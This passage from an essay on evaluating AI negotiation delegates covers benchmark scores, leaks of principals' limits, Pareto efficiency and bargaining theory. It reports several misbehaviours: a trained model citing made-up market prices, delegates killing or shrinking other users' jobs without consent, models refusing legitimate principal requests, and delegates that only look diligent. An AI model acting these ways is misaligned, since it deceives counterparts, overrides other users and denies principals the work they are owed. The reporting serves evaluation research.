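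Because almost every negotiation ended in agreement, the overall scores depend almost entirely on the share among closed deals, which in the price task was at or near 0 for all four models. The defensive prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 in the price task and 0.21 in the calendar task, but it barely changed GPT-4.1's scores. When Microsoft also tested counterparts that used manipulation, such as false appeals to authority, calendar scores fell sharply for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Price scores were already too low to fall much.

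Microsoft then split both scores at 0.5 to sort the negotiations into four categories:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of 0.5 or more | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

In the price task, GPT-4.1 was almost always negligent and the other three models were usually ineffective. In the calendar task, every model was robust more than half the time, and Gemini 3 Flash was robust 90% of the time. Microsoft also reports that calendar outcomes averaged below 0.5. That is hard to reconcile with the 90% unless many of the good outcomes barely reached 0.5, or the two figures combine models or prompts differently. Either way, the cut-off leaves out much of the variation in outcomes.

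The near-zero price scores do not carry over to every set-up. When Hua and colleagues ran an adapted version of the price task, GPT-4.1 captured 80% of the surplus by the same formula, and the newer GPT-5.5 captured 98.5%. Their version used their own software and more than one opponent, and either change could explain the gap. A price score from one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how much a principal would lose in another.

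The same score can mean different things in different benchmarks. A buyer that accepts the opening price scores 0 in Microsoft's task but about 0.50 in E-Commerce Bench, where suppliers open roughly halfway between the market price and their minimum. A score of 0.6 would therefore be a large improvement over accepting the opening price in Microsoft's task, but a small one in E-Commerce Bench. Evaluators can show this difference by also reporting the score of a delegate that accepts every first offer.

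### Does due diligence measure skill?

A high due diligence score shows that a delegate behaved like Microsoft's program. Whether that behavior is skilled depends on how well the program bargains, which an evaluator can test by having it play the buyer. If the program won a good price from the Gemini seller, the three "ineffective" models probably lost money on the few decisions where they differed from it. If the program also ended up near 0, the score would mostly measure how closely a delegate followed a losing strategy.

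Liu tested scripted delegates in this way. The careful one won 70% of the attainable surplus, so its conduct is worth imitating, although Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were built. Two others, which made reasonable-sounding steady concessions of 10% or 30%, served their principals properly in only 15% and 13% of scenarios, because they never produced helpful evidence or took a complaint to a higher level.

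Another weakness of counting matching decisions is that every decision has the same weight. A delegate could follow the program nine times, accept a terrible price on the tenth decision, and score 90%. It could also lose marks for making a better move than the program's. In the delivery example, a delegate might do best by offering a higher price at once in return for speed, but that would count as a mistake if the program concedes only as a last resort.

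There is some evidence that the program's habits are useful. Hua and colleagues trained a small model on the price task, first with examples to imitate and then with rewards based only on the final price. Its average opening offer fell from 96% of its limit to 36%. It revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages before training and almost never afterwards. Its share of the surplus rose from 0.17 to 0.84. The training changed several habits at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

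The same project also shows why good results aren't enough. When the researchers trained the model to haggle over second-hand goods from Craigslist, it learned to cite made-up market prices. A score based only on the final price would not penalise this, and neither would a diligence score that checked only whether the delegate opened low and conceded slowly.

An evaluator can also test the measure by varying the delegate's prompt. The benchmark's documentation, Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, lists separate instructions for gathering information, pushing back on the principal's behalf and maximising the outcome. If telling a delegate to push back raises its due diligence score but doesn't improve the price, the delegate has learned to look diligent. In the documentation's default setup, the same language model plays both sides and judges each run, so an evaluator should choose a different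 judge.

### Leaks, capitulation and broken mandates

A delegate can win a decent price and still reveal its principal's secrets or exceed its authority. Li and Shi's benchmark, PrincipalBench, scores these failures directly. In their used-car example, revealing the seller's minimum is a leak, and agreeing to $11,500 because the buyer threatens to leave is capitulation. The delegate also fails if it mentions that the seller seems keen to sell, which weakens her position without revealing a number. Other tests cover documents the delegate drafts, other people's secrets, and refusals of the principal's legitimate requests.

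The tests for refusal change the ranking. The three models that refused too much leaked information in 3% of conversations, compared with 12% for the nine models that did best overall. But they failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% of conversations, compared with 14% for the nine. A ranking by leaks alone would put the least useful delegates at the top, just as scoring only closed deals favours a delegate that rarely closes one.

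PrincipalBench records leaks, but not how much they reduce the delegate's share of the surplus. Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench measures this with a scripted counterpart. If the delegate reveals its limit, the counterpart offers exactly that amount and never improves the offer. One sentence revealing the limit cut the careful script's share from 70% to 0. Liu also added the sentence to the opening messages of two language models. It lowered their share by 30 to 32 percentage points in cases where they reached a deal both with and without it and had not already revealed the limit themselves. These are worst-case figures, because Liu programmed the counterpart to exploit every disclosure, and language models often fail to do so.

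Liu's benchmark also checks whether the delegate stayed within its mandate. Of the 17 models, 16 revealed their principal's limit more often than they broke it. When the principal tightened the limit partway through, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Surplus alone would miss many of these failures, because 29% of the agreements that breached a duty to the principal still left the principal with a positive surplus.

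Improving one kind of conduct can make the overall result worse. Liu gave Qwen3.5-9B the loyalty instructions that Li and Shi developed for PrincipalBench. The model committed fewer breaches, but its agreement rate fell from 59% to 26%, and the share of scenarios in which it reached the right outcome without a breach fell by 7 percentage points.

Evaluators should report each kind of breach next to the share of surplus, rather than subtracting a penalty for each breach to get a single number. If revealing a limit led to a worse price, the share already reflects that loss, and a penalty would count it twice. Revealing a medical diagnosis may not affect the price at all, and the harm to the principal is unrelated to the surplus from this deal.

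## Measuring the value that both principals lost

A score for one principal doesn't show where the missing value went. The buyer got only 14% of the attainable surplus, and the rest could have gone to the seller or to nobody. The two principals together lost 20 because the deal specified slow delivery. To calculate this joint loss for a deal that covers several issues, an evaluator has to work out which possible deals were efficient.

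### Finding the frontier

A package is a complete deal, with one option chosen for every issue. The evaluator lists every package and calculates what each is worth to each principal. One package dominates another if it is at least as good for both principals and better for at least one. The evaluator discards every dominated package, and the rest form the Pareto frontier.

If the buyer and the seller could choose from only three prices, they would have six packages:

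| Package | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Packages that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery at 85 | 45 | 5 | None |
| Fast delivery at 95 | 35 | 15 | None |
| Fast delivery at 105 | 25 | 25 | None |
| Slow delivery at 85 | 15 | 15 | Fast at 95, fast at 105 |
| Slow delivery at 95 | 5 | 25 | Fast at 105 |
| Slow delivery at 105 | −5 | 35 | None |

The check is quick if the evaluator sorts the list by the buyer's gain, from highest to lowest. The evaluator then goes down the list and keeps a package only if it gives the seller more than every package above it.

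Slow delivery at 105 passes this check only because the list has just three prices. Fast delivery at 115, which isn't on the list, would give the seller the same 35 and the buyer 20 more. The buyer would also refuse slow delivery at 105, because another purchase would bring a larger gain, 10. An evaluator therefore needs a list with closely enough spaced prices, and should remove any package that leaves a principal worse off than no deal.

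*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts. Each scenario had five issues with five options each, which makes 3,125 possible packages, few enough for a computer to check almost instantly.

### Money transfers and very long lists

If the principals can pay each other any amount, the price cancels out of the joint surplus. Liu and colleagues therefore find the best package one term at a time, choosing the option with the highest combined value to the two sides. For a contract with ten terms and five options each, this takes 50 additions and avoids listing almost ten million packages. The frontier is then a straight line along which the price changes but the joint surplus stays the same.

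This shortcut works only if the price can move far enough. Suppose the buyer can't pay more than 90. Fast delivery would then give the seller at most 10, which is less than the 15 from slow delivery at 85. Fast delivery would still create 20 more in total, but the buyer couldn't raise the price enough to cover the seller's extra cost, so slow delivery at 85 would be on the frontier.

The shortcut also fails when the value of one term depends on another, for example when fast delivery is useful only if the seller also installs the item. The evaluator then has to compare whole packages, and there may be far too many to check. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) tested a negotiating program on a problem with ten issues and ten billion possible proposals, and other versions of the problem have up to 50 issues.

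For problems of this size, researchers search for good packages without listing them all. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) estimated the frontier with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines the best packages found so far and drops the dominated ones. If the search misses part of the frontier, the loss will look smaller than it was. Finding one package that both principals prefer to their deal proves that they lost something, but they may still have lost something if the search finds none.

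### Four ways to measure the same loss

Once the evaluator has the frontier, the simplest measure of joint loss is the money lost, which is 20 in the example. Dividing the actual joint surplus by the largest possible joint surplus gives 15 out of 35, or 43%. The evaluator can also plot each deal as a point, with the buyer's gain on one axis and the seller's on the other, and measure the straight-line distance to the frontier. The nearest efficient deal to slow delivery at 85 is fast delivery at 105, which is 10 better for each side, so the distance is √(10² + 10²), or 14.1. Another measure is the number of packages that dominate the deal. With whole-number prices there are 21, since fast delivery dominates it at every price from 95 to 115.

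The measures react differently to choices that have nothing to do with how well the delegates bargained:

| Measure | Prices in steps of 1 | Prices in steps of 5 | Seller's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint surplus lost | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Share of attainable joint surplus | 43% | 43% | 36% |
| Distance to the frontier | 14.1 | 14.1 | 17.9 |
| Dominating packages | 21 | 5 | 21 |

The last column doubles the seller's gain. This increases the distance from 14.1 to 17.9 and changes the nearest efficient deal from fast delivery at 105 to fast delivery at 99. The joint surplus also changes, and raising the price now appears to create value, because each unit the buyer loses adds two to the seller's gain.

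Gains measured in money share a common unit, but many benchmarks use points. Li and colleagues, for example, gave each side 100 points to spread over the issues. Adding the two scores treats a point for the employer as equal to a point for the employee, which is a choice the researchers made. Whether one package dominates another doesn't depend on that choice, because stretching a principal's scale never changes which package that principal prefers.

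Money lost is the best of the four measures when both sides can pay and their gains are in the same currency. The distance then adds no information, because it always equals the money lost divided by √2. Without a common currency, an evaluator can report how much one principal could have gained without making the other worse off. In the example, fast delivery at 95 would have given the buyer 20 more and left the seller with the same 15. At 115, the seller would have gained all 20 instead. Splitting the joint loss between buyer and seller therefore requires choosing a price.

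### Measures from automated negotiation

These measures are much older than language-model delegates. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes the International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which researchers have held every year since 2010. The programs bargain on a shared platform called GENIUS. Each program is given only its own preferences, but the organisers know both sides' preferences and can score every deal.

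ANAC graded programs by the average utility they won for their own side, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025). Other measures included the sum of both sides' utilities and the distance to theoretical ideals of a fair division. According to its code documentation, TU Delft's *MultilateralAnalysis*, GENIUS can also compute the frontier and a deal's distance from it, but it caps how many packages it analyses. NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, offers similar tools and a function for finding dominating packages.

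An ANAC-style tournament in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) illustrates why researchers need both kinds of score. The program RandomCounterOfferParty reached a deal every time and ended on average only 0.045 from the frontier, but its own side got a utility of 0.440 while its opponents got 0.957. HardlinerParty failed to reach a deal in half of its negotiations and its average distance was 0.507, yet it got 0.496 for its own side. Distance to the frontier alone would rank RandomCounterOfferParty higher, even though it served its principal worse.

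In the delivery example, too, a delegate can fail its principal completely without adding to the joint loss. Fast delivery at 85 is on the frontier, so the joint loss is zero, but the buyer gets the entire surplus and the seller gets only what another customer would have paid. At 82 the seller would be better off with no deal, but the joint gain would still be at its maximum.

Good ANAC results are also weak evidence that a program understands its counterpart. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues cite research on MiCRO, a strategy that neither learns nor models its opponent. It beat the strongest entrants from four editions of the competition by exploiting regularities in the test problems.

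### What pairs of language models leave behind

In the study by Li and colleagues, models from two families negotiated 160 times and reached 154 deals, in about six turns on average. Only one deal (0.7%) was on the frontier. On average, the delegates lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Each scenario included one issue on which both sides wanted the same option, but the delegates didn't choose it in 76.6% of deals.

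Li and colleagues also calculated the average result of picking a package at random from those that both sides would accept. A random package is on the frontier 1.1% of the time, loses 24.1% of the joint value on average, and gets the shared-interest issue right 24.8% of the time. Compared with the random average for the same scenario, the delegates' deals lost 3.7 percentage points less of the joint value, only about 15% of the possible improvement. On the other two measures, the delegates did no better than chance.

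The 20.5% may also understate the loss, because it is a share of total value and not of surplus, which is the value a deal adds over no agreement. Each side's reservation value was 30% of its maximum, or 30 points. Suppose the best package is worth 150 points to the two sides together. Without a deal, they would have their combined reservation values of 60, so a deal can add up to 90 points. A loss of 20.5% is then about 31 points, or 34% of that surplus. *PieArena* (2026), another negotiation benchmark, avoids this problem by measuring both the total gain and each side's share relative to what the sides would get without a deal.

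Liu and colleagues counted any deal within 5% of the frontier as efficient. They also measured whether deals were reasonably even, which on the frontier meant that each side got at least about 28% of the joint surplus. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest share of efficient agreements, at 21.2%, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both efficient and reasonably even, so more than half of its efficient deals were too uneven. For GPT-5.4, 14.5% of agreements were efficient and 8.1% were both.

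The average share of the joint surplus captured ranged from 57% to 67% across models. It fell to between 29% and 54% when Liu and colleagues gave a score of zero to failed negotiations and to individually irrational deals, which left one side worse off than no deal. Few negotiations ran out of time, so much of the drop probably comes from the irrational deals.

The ranking of models can also change with the values that researchers assign to the contract terms. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first on the product of the two sides' gains, which is higher when the total gain is larger and more evenly split. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts with diminishing returns on the non-price terms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtook it.

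In *NegotiationGym*, Mangla, Hokamp and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o negotiate the price of a laptop, and in some runs an AI coach advised one or both of them between negotiations. With a limit of 20 turns, they always reached a deal and lost no surplus. With a limit of 10 turns, some negotiations failed in every version. Coaching only the seller shifted surplus toward the seller but lost the most surplus overall, while coaching both sides produced the fewest failures. Each version had only 20 negotiations, so the exact ranking of the versions may not replicate.

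### One delegate for each user or one for everyone

Another way to measure joint loss is to compare the results of separate delegates with those of a single delegate that serves everybody. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) made this comparison in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios where several users shared a limited resource. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each asked a delegate to run a queue of jobs overnight, but the jobs needed more computing budget than the group had. The separate delegates could send each other messages. Paliskara and colleagues knew the value of each job and could calculate the best possible plan exactly.

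| Shared resource | Opus 5, separate delegates | Opus 5, single delegate | Sonnet 5, separate delegates | Sonnet 5, single delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for merging code | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic appointments | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible plan. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost a slot got a new one. In a fourth environment, which covers group food orders and travel bookings, a single delegate fulfilled one user's specific request about twice as often as separate delegates did. Three of the environments, with 74 scenarios, form a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running it once with separate Opus 5 delegates takes about 3.4 billion tokens (units of text the model processes),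 so few researchers will be able to repeat the run often.

The comparison separates the loss caused by splitting the work from the loss caused by the model's other failings. With the computing budget, separate Opus 5 delegates fell 70 percentage points short of the best plan. A single Opus 5 delegate fell 36 points short, so about half of the loss would have occurred without a second delegate. An evaluator who compared the team only with the best plan could easily blame all 70 points on the delegates' interaction.

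The remaining 34 points don't have a single cause. Serving everyone with one delegate removes several obstacles at once, because that delegate sees every user's request, doesn't have to wait for messages and has no rival for the budget. In the delivery example, a single delegate acting for both sides would know what speed is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. If it chose fast delivery and two separate delegates didn't, the split would have caused the loss, but the evaluator still wouldn't know whether the two lacked information or didn't bargain hard enough with each other.

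A single delegate's success rate isn't an upper limit on what separate delegates can achieve either. When Paliskara and colleagues gave the separate clinic delegates stricter instructions, such as not to send urgent patients elsewhere, Opus 5's success rate rose to 95.3%, above the single delegate's 84.3%.

It is also hard to tell from the group score how each user fared. In the computing environment, delegates running on GPT and Qwen models often killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, though the users whose jobs were stopped may well have lost. So when separate delegates score lower than a single delegate, total value has been lost, but not every principal is necessarily worse off.

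### Joint loss without accommodation

Two delegates that go easy on each other can end up below the frontier, but so can almost any other pair. In the study by Li and colleagues, 98.9% of random packages missed the frontier. Humans also leave joint value behind, and private information can make even skilled bargainers miss some efficient deals.

The failures in *Worse Together* often had mundane causes. As the number of users sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of GPT-5.6-sol delegates that took any action fell from 82% to 25%. In the group orders and bookings, the delegate that completed the purchase had been sent the user's request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had the message in its working context in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked the purchase until the delegate had read its messages. The request was fulfilled in 73.1%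 of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of unchanged reruns.

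## Choosing the best attainable result as the reference

Making delegates read their messages before a purchase fixed some of the failed cases in *Worse Together*, so part of that loss was avoidable. Evaluators can rarely rerun a negotiation with one fault removed, so they usually have to work out what a good delegate could have achieved. The answer depends on what they assume about the other side. The table gives four possible references for the buyer who got slow delivery at 85, a gain of 15.

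| Reference | What the buyer could have had | Buyer's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The whole surplus | Fast delivery at 85, a gain of 45 | 30 |
| The best reply to the actual counterpart | Fast delivery at 95, a gain of 35, if the counterpart would go no lower | 20 |
| Equilibrium between two loyal delegates | Fast delivery at about 102.5, a gain of 27.5 | 12.5 |
| The best result that any rules could reach under private information | An average over many negotiations | No figure for a single deal |

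The references usually become less demanding from top to bottom, but a very stubborn counterpart or a different assumption about information can change the order.

### The whole surplus

By this standard, the buyer's delegate should win everything the seller could give up before it would prefer no deal. The buyer is 30 short of that, and the seller is 25 short of its own best deal. Of the combined 55, 20 is the joint loss and 35 was unavoidable. With fast delivery at any price p, the buyer is p − 85 short and the seller is 120 − p short, so the total is always 35.

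If the reference is the whole surplus, two equally good delegates will each fall short by about half of it on average. Half the surplus may be the most a delegate could win from a skilled counterpart, but it is a poor result against a weak one. This reference is easy to calculate, because it requires only the possible deals and the two reservation values, and it works well for ranking delegates that face the same counterpart.

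### The best reply to the actual counterpart

A delegate's best reply is the strategy that gains the most for its principal against a particular counterpart. Suppose the seller's delegate is a program that accepts fast delivery only at 95 or more. The buyer could have gained 35, so its delegate's shortfall is 20. If the program's minimum is 115 instead, the best reply gains the buyer 15, the same as it gained from slow delivery at 85. The buyer's delegate would have no shortfall, even though the seller missed out on 20.

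The reference strategy should use only information that the delegate had. In the earlier example, the sellers' minimum prices for fast delivery are spread evenly between 85 and 120. A delegate that knew each minimum would win the buyer 17.5 on average. One that knew only the range, and could make a single offer, would do best to offer 102.5 and would win 8.75 on average. The delegate isn't to blame for the difference, because it couldn't see the sellers' minimums.

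When the counterpart is a script, an evaluator can calculate the best strategy against it, as TERMS-Bench does with its computed oracle. A language model's possible responses are too varied for that calculation. The evaluator can instead have several delegates negotiate with the same model and use the highest average result as a lower bound on the best attainable result.

### Two loyal delegates

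If both delegates are loyal and equally skilled, neither can expect the whole surplus. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides would choose the deal that maximizes the product of their surpluses. For fast delivery at price p, the product is (120 − p)(p − 85), which peaks at 306.25 when p is 102.5. For slow delivery, the product peaks at only 56.25, when the price is 82.5. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore fast delivery at 102.5.

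Nash derived this rule from four conditions. No other deal may be better for both sides than the chosen one. If the two sides are in identical positions, they must do equally well. The chosen deal must stay the same if one side's scores are rescaled, and also if other deals are removed. The condition about scale is useful for benchmarks that score deals in points because the Nash solution, unlike the sum of the two scores, doesn't depend on how researchers set the scales.

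The buyer falls 12.5 short of the Nash solution and the seller 7.5, for the joint loss of 20. Using any other price for fast delivery as the reference would give the same total. At 112, for example, the buyer would be 3 short and the seller 17.

Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, derives a different rule, the Kalai solution, from a model in which backing down lowers a bargainer's payoff. It gives the two sides gains in a fixed proportion, most simply equal gains. In the delivery example it also picks 102.5. But suppose the buyer can't pay more than 90. Of the deals still possible, fast delivery at 90 has the highest Nash product, with a surplus of 30 for the buyer and 5 for the seller. A rule of equal gains would pick slow delivery at 82.5, with a surplus of 7.5 each.

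Nash's rule doesn't describe how the bargaining happens. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it as a series of alternating offers in which each round of delay costs both sides something. Let δ_B be the fraction of its gain that the buyer keeps after waiting one round, and δ_S the same for the seller. Whoever makes an offer gives the other side just enough that it has no reason to wait. If the buyer's share is x when the buyer proposes, and the seller's share is y when the seller proposes, then:

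1 − x = δ_S y and 1 − y = δ_B x, so x = (1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B δ_S)

If each side keeps 90% of its gain after each round of delay, the side that makes the first offer gets 52.6% of the surplus. In the delivery example, the price is then 101.6 if the buyer opens and 103.4 if the seller does. As the share kept per round rises equally for both sides toward 100%, the two prices converge on the Nash price of 102.5. An impatient buyer that keeps only 40% per round, facing a seller that keeps 90%, gets 15.6% of the surplus even if the buyer opens.

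### An audit of supply-chain negotiations

Liang and Xu compared language models with an equilibrium of this type in 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The best order equals average demand and creates a surplus of about $2,161 when demand is high and $961 when it is low. The two sides have ten rounds to agree, and both get nothing if they fail.

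The reference is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's and each side draws sensible conclusions from the offers it sees. When the buyer opens, the size of its order reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. When the seller opens, a buyer with high demand accepts, while a buyer with low demand makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average. If buyers are impatient, one with high demand would like to pass for one with low demand and pay less. A buyer with low demand prevents this by ordering slightly less than it needs, because a buyer with high demand would lose too much by ordering so little.

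Liang and Xu started from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu, which covers only negotiations that the seller opens. They themselves worked out the case where the buyer opens, and they show that their solution is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one. A delegate could therefore depart from the reference and still be bargaining well.

Both the equilibrium and the best models realized nearly the whole surplus. On average, the nine models missed 4.6 percentage points of it. Contracts for the wrong quantity accounted for 2.9 of those points, failed negotiations for 1.1 and individually irrational deals for 0.6. The strongest group of models always reached agreement and captured 98.9% of the surplus, while the weakest group captured 91.0%.

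The irrational deals came almost entirely from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini reached them in 36.2% of its agreements and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same weak group but does reason, did so in 2.9%. Most of the errors were arithmetic. In one case a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units it could expect to resell for $2,161, while noting privately that the price left it a small profit.

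The models also split the surplus more evenly than the equilibrium. When the buyer kept 40% per round and the seller 90%, the equilibrium gave the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the models' buyers got 40%. When the rates were swapped, the equilibrium gave the buyer 91% and the models 71%. Measured against the equilibrium, the more patient side's delegate underserved its principal in both cases, and the other principal gained.

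When a model negotiated with itself, the division depended heavily on the provider. Buyers got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu then had the three strongest models negotiate with each other in both roles. All 1,440 of these negotiations ended in agreement. The table adds the results of the same models bargaining with themselves, and shows the buyer's share of the surplus:

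| Seller's delegate | GPT-5.2 as buyer | Gemini 3 Pro as buyer | Qwen3-Max as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest model against other providers, partly because it averaged 67% as a buyer, compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. But of the two averages, only Gemini's includes easy wins against Qwen3-Max, which was the weakest seller against every buyer. Against any given seller, Qwen3-Max won the largest share, although its lead over Gemini was small when GPT-5.2 was selling. A ranking that averages over different opponents can therefore mislead, which is one reason the choice of pairings matters.

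The table also gives a lower bound on the value of the best reply. GPT-5.2 earned its buyer an average of $607 from a GPT-5.2 seller. Qwen3-Max earned $918 from the same seller, so the best reply was worth at least about $311 more, or a fifth of the average surplus. GPT-5.2 fell only 7 percentage points short of the equilibrium, which would have given the buyer 45%, but 21 points short of the best result any buyer achieved against that seller.

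The models' notes suggest some reasons for the differences. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 tended to reason about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max as a seller mostly responded with its cost plus a margin. The notes don't establish how training produced these differences. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Liang and Xu expect that such shares will need to be measured again with each generation.

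### What a round of delay costs

The models took more than twice as many rounds as in equilibrium, and their ranking changed completely once Liang and Xu applied the penalty for delay. Qwen3-Max took the most rounds, so it fell from 98.7% of the surplus to 50.8%, below every model in the weakest group.

This loss from delay is hard to take literally. If a side loses 10% of its remaining gain each round, half the gain is gone in less than seven rounds, or just over a minute for two programs that take ten seconds per round. By comparison, a firm that pays 10% interest a year loses about 0.04 cents by waiting a minute for $2,000.

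Liang and Xu also ran negotiations with every mention of delay costs removed from the prompts. The models took 4.02 rounds, compared with 3.39 in the matching negotiations with delay costs, but captured about the same share of the surplus (94.9% against 95.2%). The strongest models also took more rounds than the weakest while agreeing on better contracts. Extra rounds may therefore help models find a good deal with little harm to the principal. They would do more harm if a person had to approve each offer, or if a rival might take the contract in the meantime. In those cases, an evaluator should measure the actual time taken and how much the principal lost because of it.

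Without a cost of delay, the theory no longer predicts how the two sides will divide the surplus, because any division can be an equilibrium. If delay costs each side even a little, the theory predicts a division that depends on the ratio of the two costs. A buyer whose delay costs are twice the seller's gets about a third of the surplus, however small both costs are. An evaluator who uses an equal split as the reference therefore assumes that delay costs both sides about the same.

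### Losses that private information makes unavoidable

Nash's and Rubinstein's solutions assume that each side knows what the deal is worth to the other. Loyal delegates usually try to hide what it is worth to their principals, which can prevent good deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that this loss is often unavoidable.

Suppose a seller's cost and a buyer's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side knows only its own figure. Ideally they would trade whenever the value v exceeds the cost c, which happens half the time and produces an average gain of 1/6 per negotiation. By the theorem, no bargaining rules can achieve this if both sides act in their own interest, both expect at least to break even, and nobody outside the deal subsidizes it.

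It is difficult to give both sides a reason to be honest. A buyer is tempted to understate its value to get a lower price, and a seller is tempted to overstate its cost. The rules could remove both temptations by charging the buyer only c and paying the seller v, because lying would then never improve the liar's price. But the buyer and seller would each gain v − c, while the trade creates only v − c in total. Someone else would have to supply the difference, which averages 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that fully efficient trade can't work with a smaller subsidy.

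Without a subsidy, the best rules allow trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. To find the average gain, let d be the difference v − c. Its probability density is 1 − d when d is positive, so the average gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. Two simpler rules show how little there is left to win by bargaining:

| Rule | Average joint gain | Share of the ideal |
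|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever v exceeds c (full information) | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rules under private information | 9/64 | 84% |
| A fixed price of 1/2, which either side may refuse | 1/8 | 75% |
| One take-it-or-leave-it offer from the seller | 1/8 | 75% |

Even under the best rules, delegates lose about 16% of the possible gain through no fault of their own, and they reach a deal in only 56% of the cases where one would benefit both sides. The share of gain lost is much smaller than the share of deals missed because the missed deals are the ones with the least to gain. A benchmark that counts every missed worthwhile deal as a delegate's failure would wrongly penalize a pair that did as well as possible.

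A simple procedure achieves the 9/64. Both sides name a price simultaneously, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In equilibrium, a buyer with value v names 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c names 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52, so they miss a deal that would have created a surplus of 0.2.

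The calculation assumes that both sides bargain strategically. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) reports that people in earlier experiments came close to this equilibrium when they couldn't talk first, and exceeded the theoretical maximum when they could. In the paper's own experiment, each side had only two possible values, so perfect efficiency was possible in theory. Participants failed to reach it even after talking face to face, because some misstated their values. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces equilibrium play with simpler reasoning about the other side and finds that much of the original analysis still holds.

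Two delegates that told each other the truth could therefore beat this reference and collect the full 1/6, but each would also expose its principal to any counterpart that lied. A result above 9/64 may come from openness between the delegates rather than skill, and Li and Shi's benchmark would count that openness as a leak.

The theorem also requires real uncertainty about whether a worthwhile deal exists, a condition that *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) repeats for negotiations over several assets. If every buyer valued an item at more than 100 and every seller could supply it for less, both sides would always accept a fixed price of 100. In Liang and Xu's supply chain, only the buyer has private information and a profitable contract always exists, so the theorem doesn't explain the models' missing 4.6%. The loss shrinks when many buyers and sellers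 trade together, according to research that *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews.

No equilibrium under private information can beat the 9/64 that the best rules achieve on average, and many do worse. An evaluator who compares delegates with one particular equilibrium may therefore miss a loss that a better bargaining procedure could have avoided.

### Delegates with goals of their own

So far, "loyal delegate" has meant one that shares its principal's goals. The theory of strategic delegation holds that a principal can sometimes do better with a delegate whose goals differ from its own. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that delegation can commit a bargainer to a position. A buyer who says "I won't pay more than 95" may be bluffing, but can make the limit binding by sending a delegate that has no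 authority to pay more.

In the delivery example, suppose the buyer picks a delegate that values the item at 25 less than the buyer does, with either kind of delivery. The delegate's limit for fast delivery is then 95 instead of 120, and it can't accept slow delivery at any price the seller would take. If the seller's delegate believes this and the two split the apparent surplus, they agree on fast delivery at 90. The buyer gains 40 instead of the 27.5 it would gain with a delegate that shared its values.

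The seller can do the same. If its delegate overstates the cost by 25, the seller's minimum for fast delivery rises to 110, which exceeds the buyer's limit of 95, so there is no deal. Each principal chose a delegate that would have served it well against an ordinary counterpart, but together they lose the whole surplus of 35.

Even one tough delegate can reduce the joint surplus. Suppose the buyer meets sellers whose minimum prices are spread evenly between 85 and 120, and the delegates always split the difference between the two limits. If the buyer's delegate uses the true limit of 120, every negotiation ends in a deal and the buyer gains 8.75 on average. If it negotiates as though the limit were 108, about a third of the negotiations fail, but the buyer's average gain rises to 11.7. The sellers' average gain falls from 8.75 to about 3.8, and the joint surplus falls by about 12%. An evaluator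 who counted each failed negotiation as a mistake would penalize the delegate for a strategy that earned its principal a third more.

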